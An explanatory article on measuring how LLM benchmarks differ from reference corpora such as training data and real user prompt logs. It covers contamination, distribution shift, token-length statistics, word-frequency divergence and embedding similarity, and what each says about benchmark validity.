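# Measuring how a benchmark differs from a reference corpus, and what this says about the validity of LLM evaluation

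## What does it mean for a benchmark to differ from a reference corpus?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of large language models (LLMs) publish their models' benchmark scores, and other people take those scores as evidence of how the models will handle text outside the test. A reference corpus is a collection of text that researchers compare with a benchmark, such as a model's training data, a log of real users' prompts, or another benchmark. The two can differ in text length, vocabulary and subject, and researchers can measure each difference. The significance of a measured difference for the scores depends a good deal on the choice of reference corpus.

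The comparison treats both collections as samples. Let Q stand for the distribution behind the benchmark, meaning the probability of each possible test item, and P for the distribution behind the reference corpus. For a log of prompts, P describes what those users tend to type. Q is more of an idealisation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and describe the items of each as a sample from a much larger conceptual set, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their items. Another 12.3% relied wholly on datasets that were conveniently available, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so Q for a benchmark built from AIME is a distribution of problems suited to solving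 by hand, and a model's score on them does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

### One test item, as tokens and as a vector

An instance is a single question, along with any passage or instructions that accompany it. One example is "What is the capital of China?", which Qwen, the team that builds Alibaba's language models, uses as a sample query in the documentation of one of its models. The same question could equally be a quiz item with "Beijing" as the answer.

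Before a language model processes the question, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The question has 29 characters and six words, so it comes to seven or eight tokens by that rule. In *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, Sanders (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which splits into six tokens, three of them for the unusual name "tiktoken". The average token length of a dataset is the mean number of tokens per instance. Exact counts depend on the tokenizer, so this average is meaningful only if the tokenizer is named.

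An embedding represents the same question in a different way. A neural network called an encoder turns the whole text into a single vector, a list of numbers, and its training tends to place texts with related meanings close together. The encoders that Ciancone, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *MTEB-French*, compared produce vectors of between 384 and 4,096 numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

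$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the sample output on GitCode's *C Qwen3 Embedding Reranker 0.6B* page, the question about China scores 0.762 against the sentence "The capital of China is Beijing." and 0.141 against a short passage about gravity. The sentence that answers the question scores higher, as it should, but this is evidence that the two texts are related, not that one could replace the other. The sample code also puts an instruction before the question, asking for passages that answer it, and a different instruction could change the score.

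Comparing whole collections takes one more step, in which researchers summarise many embeddings on each side and compute a distance between the summaries.

### Three kinds of reference corpus

When the reference corpus is training data, the comparison addresses contamination, which is the presence in that data of test items or close equivalents. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likens a contaminated test to an exam whose questions the student received beforehand. How much contamination matters depends on the item. Recall is a good way to answer the question about China, which tests recall, but not GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers intended as a test of multi-step reasoning. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, and Bean and colleagues read the drop as a likely sign of contamination.

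Closeness to training data is therefore a warning that a benchmark's results may not generalize. Ciancone and colleagues suggest computing the similarity between training and test sets to check that they are "far enough apart to draw general conclusions". But closeness doesn't prove that test items were copied. A training corpus contains many sentences about capital cities that are not copies of any quiz item. It may also contain semantic duplicates, which share an item's underlying task but not its wording, so a comparison of wording could miss them.

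When the reference corpus is a log of real user prompts, the question is whether the benchmark represents how people will use the model, so similarity is desirable. A quiz on capital cities is poor evidence of how well a model will summarise contracts, even if the questions were carefully kept out of the training data. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) takes from educational testing the principle that scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieves benchmark items relevant to a practitioner's own use case, which helps the practitioner see what the tests cover and where coverage is thin.

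Choosing the users is the hard part, because general-purpose models have no single use. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) found that 16 of the 26 benchmarks it examined did nothing to mitigate the risk of defining the task too broadly to cover reasonably. A benchmark can resemble the average chat log and still differ greatly from what a particular hospital or law firm needs.

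The third possibility is to compare a benchmark with its parent, the larger collection that supplied its items, or with a sibling, another test built to the same plan. This can show whether the sample is typical. The safety benchmark AILuminate, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has two unusually closely matched siblings. The nonprofit MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from one pool, with 12,000 prompts in each, and keeps the official set confidential so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. The two sets should differ only by chance, so a large difference would point to a fault in the draw. A translated benchmark and a native one are less closely matched. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examines whether the translated version can replace the native one and still lead to the same conclusions about models, which is a stronger requirement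 than having similar text.

Closeness to a parent or sibling is normally a merit too, except when people are assembling a suite of many datasets. They want variety, and two near-identical datasets waste effort. Ciancone and colleagues measured similarity partly to help choose future additions that would not give redundant results.

These demands can conflict. Training data includes a lot of ordinary human writing, so a benchmark that represents what people ask will resemble the training data to some degree. Making the benchmark as different from that data as possible could also make it less representative of real use.

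### Changed inputs and changed tasks

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution used to train or test a model and the one to which the conclusions are applied. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes several cases, using x for an input and y for its correct label or answer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that links an input to its answer, P(y | x), stays fixed. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. Likewise, if a benchmark contains neat questions like the one about China while users type "capital of china??" or paste in a page of notes first, the inputs have shifted but the right answer is the same.

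Label shift changes the mix of answers but keeps the inputs typical of each answer the same. *MTEB-French* deliberately introduced such a shift in a dataset of titles from HAL, a French archive of scholarly papers. The human and social sciences supplied 58,706 of the roughly 85,000 titles collected, about 69%. To make the classes more even, *MTEB-French* randomly removed titles from the two largest, which cut that share to 6,701 of 26,233, about 26%. A comparison of the raw and final sets would detect the change, because a smaller share of titles from these fields changes the mix of words and embeddings.

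Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. The textbook gives an extreme example in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but every label flips, so that every cat is now labeled a dog. The inputs alone can't show that anything has changed. In a milder example, two history quizzes contain the question "What is the capital of China?", but one is about the present and the other is about 1935, when the answer was Nanjing. If the date appears only in the answer key, the question texts are identical and any score of their similarity will be perfect.

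Scoring rules can also shift without being seen. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. If the expected answer is "Beijing", strict exact matching would reject "Beijing, of course", though few users would mind the extra words.

So a comparison of input texts can detect covariate shift and will usually pick up label shift, but it is blind to a change of task that leaves the wording alone. The distinction has a practical consequence because a covariate shift is, in principle, correctable. Let s(x) be a model's expected score on input x. The benchmark estimates the average of s(x) under Q, while the user cares about the average under P. If s(x) is the same in both settings, then

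$$\sum_x p(x)\,s(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,s(x)$$

where p and q are the probabilities of x under P and Q. In words, weight each benchmark item by how much more or less common its kind is in real use. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model gets 90% on short factual questions and 50% on questions about long documents. A benchmark with 80% short questions gives it 82%. Users whose prompts are 30% short and 70% long would see 62%, and weights of 0.375 and 3.5 on the two types recover that figure from the benchmark results. Had the model scored 70% on both types, the same difference in the mix would not have moved its average at all.

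The textbook presents this weighting as a way to correct training, and estimates the ratio by fitting a classifier to tell the two collections apart. The method needs inputs from P but not their correct answers, so a log of prompts would be enough. It fails where p(x) is positive and q(x) is zero, because no weight can make up for a kind of prompt that the benchmark lacks. It also fails when the task changes, because s(x) is no longer the same function, and someone has to collect new answers and score the model again.

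### From a score on Q to a claim about P

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes a similar view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who emphasized validating the inferences people draw from a score more than the test itself. Validity therefore depends on the claim, and a benchmark can be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they want greater clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

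When we compare corpora, we use a score on Q to support a claim about performance on P. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists three statistical conditions that LLM researchers already know: the items should be a representative sample, the test set should be independent of the test-taker, and there should be enough items. Mismatch with real use violates the first condition, contamination violates the second, and a small benchmark may have too few items to meet the third. Measurements of text are directly relevant to the first two conditions, and they can help show how much variety a small set contains.

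Psychologists also want reasons for the choice of tasks and for what counts as an error, and they expect scores from independently built tests of the same ability to agree. Textual similarity cannot establish any of this. *Gold vs. Translation* cites medical research in which high scores on exam benchmarks such as MedQA failed to predict performance on real clinical records. Exam questions and patient records look different, but researchers had to test the models on the records to find out how far performance would fall. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

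### Token counts and embeddings in published benchmarks

*MTEB-French*, which tests encoders rather than chatbots, reports both kinds of measurement. Its table of datasets gives the average number of tokens per sample under OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, which ranges from 8.8 for a clustering task built on school material to 24,530.8 for the documents in a collection of legislation. Ciancone and colleagues used the table to interpret their finding that a model's maximum input length correlated only weakly with its average rank (0.336). Many of the datasets contain short texts, 14 of them averaging under 50 tokens, so the ability to read long texts could have little effect on rank.

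To compare meaning, they embedded 90 random samples from each dataset, averaged the vectors into one centroid per dataset, and took the cosine similarity of every pair of centroids. (They name the large version of the multilingual-e5 encoder in the text but the small one in the captions.) All the similarities fell between 0.89 and 1, a range they call hard to interpret, so they added a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Tasks that reuse the same underlying data were highly similar, which is reassuring, though this is a fairly easy test to pass.

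AILuminate treats the same measurements as a precaution. Ghosh and colleagues list ways a benchmark could mislead its users, with possible remedies for each. They include visual analysis of prompt length and embedding distribution as a possible remedy for three problems: prompts may vary too little, writers may have padded the set with small variations on the same prompts, or prompts may have a telltale property, such as a known length, that lets a system score unrealistically well.

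The report includes plots of both. One shows embeddings of the prompts by supplier, which is a comparison of siblings. The other compares the prompts' length in characters with that of two outside datasets: LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains real conversations, and WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic safety dataset. Ghosh and colleagues removed outliers from both datasets before plotting, so the chart omits the unusually long prompts that some real users write. General chat is also not quite the right P for this benchmark, because its prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users asking for hazardous material. The register separately lists the risk that real-world inputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. The remedy it gives is to compare the test set with prompts from a production system and disclose the variation, which Ghosh and colleagues mark as not adopted.

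## What can token counts show?

Length is the easiest property of a benchmark to compare with real use, and often the only one that can be compared. Companies that serve language models rarely publish what their customers type, but some publish how many tokens each request contained. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) released a record of 6.12 billion requests that includes token counts and times but no prompts.

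### What goes into the average

The average token length, the total number of tokens divided by the number of instances, depends on what is counted as part of an instance. A multiple-choice item has a question, answer options and sometimes a passage. Evaluation software adds a template of instructions and may put a few solved examples in front. Suppose the question takes 30 tokens, the options 40, the template 20 and the solved examples 350. The item is then 30, 70, 90 or 440 tokens long, depending on where the count stops. When comparing a benchmark with real prompts, it makes sense to count everything the model receives in both cases. The template is better left out of a comparison with training text, because it repeats the same words in every item.

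Logs of real use raise the same difficulty. Chat and agent software usually resends the earlier conversation with every new message, so most of a late request is old text. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At the median, a Claude Code step reread 126,180 tokens of earlier context and added 857 new ones. Either figure could reasonably be reported as the input length, although they differ by a factor of nearly 150.

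The choice of tokenizer can substantially change how many tokens a number takes. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested models on four-digit numbers such as 4821, which take five tokens in the Qwen and SmolLM2 models and three in Llama and OLMo. A benchmark full of such numbers would therefore have a higher token count with a Qwen model than with a Llama model, even though the text is identical.

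Differences between languages can be larger. "What is the capital of China?" has 29 characters, and its Chinese equivalent, 中国的首都是哪里？, has nine. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, they take up 29 and 27 bytes. Many tokenizers start from single bytes and learn to merge sequences that occur often in their training text. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Chinese might need about six tokens for the Chinese question, while one trained on none could need 27. So if an English benchmark appears shorter than a multilingual prompt log, the tokenizer may be responsible for part of the gap.

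Character counts don't depend on a tokenizer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of needlessly long answers, measures excess length in characters for this reason. That works well within one language but not between languages, as the comparison of nine characters with 29 shows. The safest course is to run one named tokenizer over both collections and give separate results for each language.

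### Why a mean misleads

Five items with lengths of 20, 22, 25, 28 and 405 tokens have a mean length of 100, although none of them is close to 100 tokens long. Their median, the middle value, is 25. A second set with lengths of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 also has a mean of 100, so comparing the means would show no difference between two sets that have no lengths in common.

Real data can be just as skewed. The new tokens in each Claude Code step had a median of 857 but a mean of 8,479, which is higher than the 90th percentile of 5,342. The mean is this high partly because providers keep earlier context in a temporary cache, and when the cached copy expires, the whole context counts as new. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these expiries accounted for 3.8 times as many tokens as the input that was actually new.

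The simplest fix is to report quantiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the length that 90% of the items do not exceed. A two-row table of the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles, with one row for each collection, is enough for many purposes.

When a single number would be useful, there are two common choices. Let F_Q(t) be the share of benchmark items with at most t tokens, and F_P(t) the same share for the reference corpus. Each traces a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as t grows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D is the largest vertical gap between the curves, and the Wasserstein distance W is the area between them:

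$$D = \max_t\,|F_Q(t)-F_P(t)| \qquad\qquad W = \int_0^\infty |F_Q(t)-F_P(t)|\,dt$$

For the two sets of five items, D is 0.8, because four of the first five items are shorter than, say, 50 tokens and none of the second five are. For sets of equal size, W is the average difference in length when both sets are sorted and their items paired in order. Here it is (78 + 77 + 75 + 73 + 303) / 5 = 121.2 tokens. An item's length would have to change by this much on average to turn one set of lengths into the other.

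W is much more sensitive to extreme values than D. If the 405-token item had 40,500 tokens instead, D would stay at 0.8 while W would rise to about 8,140. This sensitivity is useful if the long prompt reflects real use of the model, but not if someone pasted the text by accident. Real prompts span several orders of magnitude, so it often makes sense to take logarithms of the token counts before computing W. A change from 100 tokens to 200 then counts as much as one from 10,000 to 20,000.

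Chance also produces some distance. If someone drew 80 prompts at random from a very large log, D between the sample and the log would exceed about 0.15 one time in twenty. With samples in the millions, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the distance is more informative than the p-value.

### How long real prompts are

The largest recent sources of token counts are platforms that pass requests to many different models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that the average prompt on one of them, OpenRouter, had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Nixon and colleagues studied another platform from April 2025 to April 2026. Dividing their totals gives a mean of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request, close to the later OpenRouter averages.

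It is less clear that the typical request became longer. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is "no longer a simple question", but they report means, and they found that programming drove the growth while other categories stayed relatively flat. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens. If they averaged 20,000 and all other requests stayed at 1,500, the overall mean would reach 6,000 once programming made up about a quarter of requests, but the median request would still be short.

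On the other platform, the typical request was long. The median input was thousands of tokens every month, and inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens. In their introduction, Nixon and colleagues describe a shift towards longer inputs, but their monthly breakdown shows that input lengths were broadly stable and that newer users sent longer prompts than earlier ones.

Both platforms handle requests that software sends through a programming interface, often with instructions and earlier messages attached. Logs of people chatting tend to be shorter. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), nearly 60% of the conversations in WildChat and over 90% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two older public chat logs, are under 1,000 tokens, including the model's replies. Prompt length also varies between chat logs. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected questions for models that can search the web, found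 that WildChat's prompts were on average about ten times as long as its own.

Benchmarks have a similarly wide range of token counts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts for testing chatbots, with WildBench, which draws on real user requests. *AgentServeSim* (2026) gives the context lengths for agents working through SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and BFCL v4, a test of tool use. The table compares these figures with those for real use. A dash means the source gives no figure.

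| Collection | What the count covers | Mean tokens | Median tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Prompt | 92 | – | *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* |
| WildBench | Prompt | 499 | – | *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* |
| BFCL v4 | All context, per turn | 6,603 | 3,448 | *AgentServeSim* |
| SWE-bench | All context, per turn | 13,463 | 11,115 | *AgentServeSim* |
| OpenRouter requests, late 2025 | All input | over 6,000 | – | Aubakirova and colleagues |
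| Platform requests, 2025–26 | All input | about 5,850 | thousands | Nixon and colleagues |
| Claude Code steps | Reread context | 194,361 | 126,180 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Code steps | New tokens only | 8,479 | 857 | Zhu and colleagues |

The clearest mismatch is between SWE-bench and real work with coding agents. The longest context in any SWE-bench turn was 52,724 tokens. More than three quarters of the Claude Code steps, and of the Codex steps, exceeded that in reread context alone, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the benchmark's context lengths and either agent's is at least 0.75. Some of this is due to the choice of agent, since the SWE-bench runs used a deliberately simple one, and the 43 developers may be unusually heavy users. Different tokenizers could hardly account for a tenfold gap in medians. A more basic explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that a benchmark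 task corresponds to a single request in a fresh session, whereas real projects accumulate context over many requests.

### Does length by itself change performance?

A gap in length would be harmless if models did equally well at all lengths, and they sometimes do among short prompts. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) sorted 403 prompts of 3 to 47 tokens into four groups by length. The groups' average quality scores were 4.58, 4.52, 4.69 and 4.64, with no downward trend.

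The comparison is harder for long inputs because longer tasks usually differ in other ways. WildBench's prompts are longer than MT-Bench's, but a model that graded both sets for complexity also rated WildBench's as harder (4.31 against 3.85 on a five-point scale). To separate length from difficulty, an experimenter has to lengthen the input without changing the problem.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. They separately checked whether the model could still recite the problem word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. They report accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models and four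 kinds of task.

Irrelevant essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with only spaces as filler. Performance still fell in most cases, though less consistently in the larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but the Claude results call for some caution because the figures for two unrelated tasks are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, while keeping the facts and the question the same distance apart. Accuracy dropped again, and they concluded that length alone reduces it.

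Liu disputes this for retrieval, the task of finding a stated fact. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked the model for the code. When the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about other secret codes, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at the same lengths.

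Liu's results also cast doubt on the masking test. At 32,000 tokens, masking the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower it. Masking creates a long gap in the sequence of positions. Such gaps never occur in training, so the gap may have caused the drop. Padding with whitespace can also lower accuracy. Padding MMLU questions to 4,096 tokens with whitespace lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas padding them with neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

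This leaves the effect of length on reasoning open. Liu did not try visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and most of the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Du and colleagues used models that are all well behind the current frontier. The two experiments do establish that the same number of extra tokens can leave a model's accuracy unchanged or remove most of it, depending on what the tokens contain. A match in length between a benchmark and a prompt log is therefore weak evidence that they are equally hard.

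Length may matter in another way when the reference corpus is the training data. To know exactly what the training data contained, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*) trained models from scratch on an artificial task. A typical problem gives a string of letters, such as APPL, and two operations. The first moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which gives NCCY, and the second moves the first letter to the end, which gives CCYN. The model must write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

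After training only on four-letter strings, the models got 100% of four-letter problems exactly right and 0% of those with two, three, five or six letters. They failed on shorter strings as well as longer ones, so difficulty that grows with length cannot explain the result. In one example, a model received the five letters IGLLQ and answered with four. The wrong answers still partly matched the correct ones, scoring 0.55 for three letters and 0.62 for five on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct output on which 1 is perfect. The number of operations had a similar effect. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on problems with two operations, were perfect on two and got at most 0.26% right on one or three.

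We should not expect such a sharp drop from a general-purpose model whenever a prompt is slightly longer than usual. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the data were synthetic strings of a single length. The training text of a commercial model includes almost every length up to some limit. Performance on unfamiliar lengths improved when Zhao and colleagues grouped the training strings into segments of varying length. The experiment still shows why the whole distribution of lengths matters, since we cannot tell from the average length of the training data which lengths are missing.

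### From lengths to words

Two texts of equal length may have no words in common, so the next step is to count how often each word occurs. Linguists were doing this long before LLMs. In *Comparing Corpora* (2001), Adam Kilgarriff tested several similarity measures based on the frequencies of words and short word sequences. He mixed texts from different sources in known proportions, so he knew which mixtures should be more alike. Of the measures he tested, one using the chi-squared statistic did best.

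Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, take a measure from information theory instead, which they use to study whether models score higher on benchmarks that resemble their training data. Let Q(w) now be the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) its share in the reference corpus. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

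It is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical and positive otherwise. The unigram cross-entropy (UCE) adds the entropy of the benchmark's own words, H(Q), which measures how varied they are:

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w) = H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

These formulas are easiest to understand in terms of compressing the benchmark. An efficient code gives common words shorter codewords than rare ones, ideally log₂(1/p) bits for a word with probability p. H(Q) is the average number of bits per benchmark word with a code designed for the benchmark. UCE is the average with a code designed for the reference corpus, and KL is the difference, the extra bits per word that come from using the reference corpus's code.

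Suppose there are only three words, "number", "find" and "please". They make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the text in a mathematics benchmark, and 25%, 25% and 50% of the reference corpus, which is a log of messages from polite users.

| Word | Q | P | Bits with the benchmark's code | Bits with the reference's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.000 | 2 |
| find | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.737 | 2 |
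| please | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.322 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by Q | | | 1.485 | 1.8 |

H(Q) is 1.485 bits, UCE is 1.8 bits and KL(Q‖P) is 0.315 bits per word. Each word's contribution to the divergence is also worth reporting. "Number" adds 0.5 bits, "find" adds 0.08, and "please", which is rarer in the benchmark than in the reference, subtracts 0.26. In a real comparison, a list of the largest contributions would show whether the divergence comes from the subject matter, the template or irrelevant text such as a copyright notice.

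The order of Q and P matters, and swapping them in the example gives 0.345 bits. KL(Q‖P) and UCE are large when the benchmark uses words that are rare in the reference corpus, which suits a comparison with training data. They are much less sensitive to words missing from the benchmark, because a word that users type constantly but that never appears in the benchmark adds nothing to the sum. Anyone checking whether a benchmark covers real use should therefore also look at KL(P‖Q).

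Unlike KL, UCE is also unreliable for comparing different benchmarks, because it includes H(Q). When Kim and colleagues compare several corpora with one benchmark, H(Q) is constant, so UCE and KL rank the corpora identically. H(Q) varies between benchmarks, so a benchmark with a rich vocabulary can have a higher UCE than a repetitive one even if its word frequencies match the reference corpus perfectly.

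On real text, the values are larger and the differences are smaller. Kim and colleagues pooled seven commonsense benchmarks and measured a UCE of 11.32 bits against FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The UCE was 10.93 bits against the 20% of those pages that they had selected for similarity to the benchmarks. The 0.39-bit difference means that the benchmarks' words are, on geometric average, about 31% more probable in the selected pages than in the full corpus.

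Pooling brings back the problem of length. In the set with lengths of 20, 22, 25, 28 and 405, the last item supplies 81% of the tokens, so its vocabulary would dominate Q. Similarly, two of the seven benchmarks used by Kim and colleagues supplied most of the pooled words, although all seven counted equally in the average score. Computing the frequencies for each item or benchmark before averaging them avoids this problem.

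### Zero counts, small samples and pieces of words

If a benchmark contains a word that the reference corpus lacks, such as a typing error, P(w) is zero for that word and the divergence is infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives unseen words a small positive probability. Some methods add a constant to every word's count. Kim and colleagues treat any count of zero as one and rescale the probabilities so they sum to 1.

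This choice affects the result more than one might expect. Suppose an unusual name makes up 1% of a benchmark's words and never occurs in the reference corpus. With a floor of one count in a corpus of a million words, each occurrence of the name contributes about 20 bits, which adds 0.2 bits to the average. In a corpus of a billion words, each occurrence contributes about 30 bits and the average rises by 0.3. The second corpus therefore appears further from the benchmark only because it is larger. The web corpora that Kim and colleagues used are so large that they include nearly all the benchmark vocabulary, so smoothing has little effect there. A log of a few thousand prompts will lack many words, and the smoothing method may then determine which of two benchmarks appears closer. Reference samples of equal size make the comparison fairer.

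Small benchmarks cause a different error. Suppose that two words are equally common in the reference corpus and that a benchmark consists of two words drawn at random from it. Half the time the benchmark will contain each word once, and KL will be 0. The other half it will contain the same word twice, and KL will be 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, although the true divergence is zero. UCE is 1 bit in every draw, which is correct. Estimated KL is too high in the same way whenever the benchmark is a modest sample, and rare words make the error worse. On average, sampling error lowers H(Q) by exactly as much as it raises KL, so UCE is steadier than KL when the reference corpus is large enough for P to be reliable.

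As a baseline for the benchmark's divergence, one can draw random samples of the same size from the reference corpus and measure each against the remainder, which shows how much divergence arises by chance. Kilgarriff made the related point that the difference between two corpora means little until one knows how much each varies within itself. The samples should consist of whole prompts or documents rather than scattered words, because words cluster within a text, so a prompt that mentions Nanjing once will probably mention it again.

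UCE counts whole words, although language models process tokens. Kim and colleagues avoid tokens because how a tokenizer splits words can create similarities and differences that have nothing to do with the text. For example, the name "tiktoken" splits into "t", "ik" and "token", so a page about that software would raise the count for "token" without using the word. Many tokenizers also assign different tokens to a word after a space and the same word at the start of a line, so a change in layout could look like a change in vocabulary.

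To extract words, Kim and colleagues standardise the characters, strip the punctuation and split the text at spaces. They keep capital letters, so "Find" and "find" count as different words. The method suits English, but Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so 中国的首都是哪里？ would count as one very rare word. Kim and colleagues leave such languages, and those that build long words from many parts, to future work.

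### Matching words, different tasks

Consider the instructions "Please translate the question and do not answer it" and "Please answer the question and do not translate it". They contain the same nine words, so the KL divergence between them is zero, and their lengths are equal. A model that does well on one could fail the other completely. Counting pairs or longer sequences of words would catch the difference, but most long sequences are rare or absent even in huge corpora, which makes the estimates depend heavily on smoothing. (Long exact matches are more useful for finding leaked test items.)

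The secret-code experiment shows that this is a practical problem. Liu compared contexts of up to 2,048 tokens in which another sentence gave a rival code for the queried noun with contexts that had no rival code. All the sentences followed one template and drew on the same 51 nouns. The five models' accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 without a rival code and between 0.25 and 0.52 with at least one. Changing a single noun can turn one kind of context into the other, but it would barely change the length or the word frequencies.

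Word frequencies also don't group benchmarks by what they test. Kim and colleagues compared their seven commonsense benchmarks with four others, including LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The two groups shared 60% of their word probability, about as much as each of the seven shared with the other six. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that UCE doesn't account for syntax or combinations of words, and it did not rank training corpora correctly for benchmarks of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

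Token counts also miss semantic duplicates, which express the same meaning in different words. "What is 7 times 8?" and "Compute the product of seven and eight" are the same problem but share no words, so by word frequencies they are as far apart as two sentences can be. Detecting their similarity requires a measure that represents meaning as well as wording.

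## How do embeddings turn two collections of text into a distance?

Embeddings let us compare two texts by meaning. But a benchmark of 1,000 items and a reference corpus of 100,000 texts form 100 million pairs, and reducing these to a single distance requires choosing a rule. Two collections can look identical under one rule and very different under another.

### Averages of vectors and averages of pairs

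Every method starts by using an encoder to turn the benchmark items into vectors u₁, …, u_m and the reference texts into vectors v₁, …, v_n. Both collections need the same encoder, with the same instruction if it takes one, because vectors from different encoders have no common scale. Rescaling each vector to length 1 is convenient because it preserves the vector's direction and makes the cosine of any two vectors equal to their dot product.

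The simplest rule averages the vectors on each side into a centroid, ū for the benchmark and v̄ for the reference, and takes the cosine of the two centroids, as Ciancone and colleagues did. An alternative is to take the cosine of every item with every reference text and average the results. The two rules are closely related:

$$\text{mean pairwise cosine} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} u_i\cdot v_j = \bar u\cdot\bar v \qquad\qquad \text{centroid cosine} = \frac{\bar u\cdot\bar v}{\|\bar u\|\,\|\bar v\|}$$

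Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so a varied collection has a short centroid and a repetitive one has a centroid of length close to 1. The centroid cosine divides by these lengths, so it does not reflect how varied each collection is.

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, the first for arithmetic and the second for geography. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning. Half of the texts in a benchmark are pure arithmetic, at (1, 0), and the other half are pure geography, at (0, 1). Every reference text, such as "How many more people live in Beijing than in Nanjing?", mixes the two equally and lies at (0.707, 0.707).

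The benchmark's centroid is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the reference texts, so the centroid cosine is 1.00, a perfect match. But each benchmark item's best match among the reference texts has a cosine of only 0.71, and a model could answer both kinds of benchmark question without being able to combine them.

The mean pairwise cosine between the benchmark and the reference is 0.71, which avoids the false perfect score. But if we pair the benchmark's items with one another, half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have a cosine of 0, for a mean of 0.50. By this measure, the benchmark is more similar to the reference than to itself. A high mean can come from a lack of variety as easily as from a good match, so it is hard to interpret without the same average computed within each collection.

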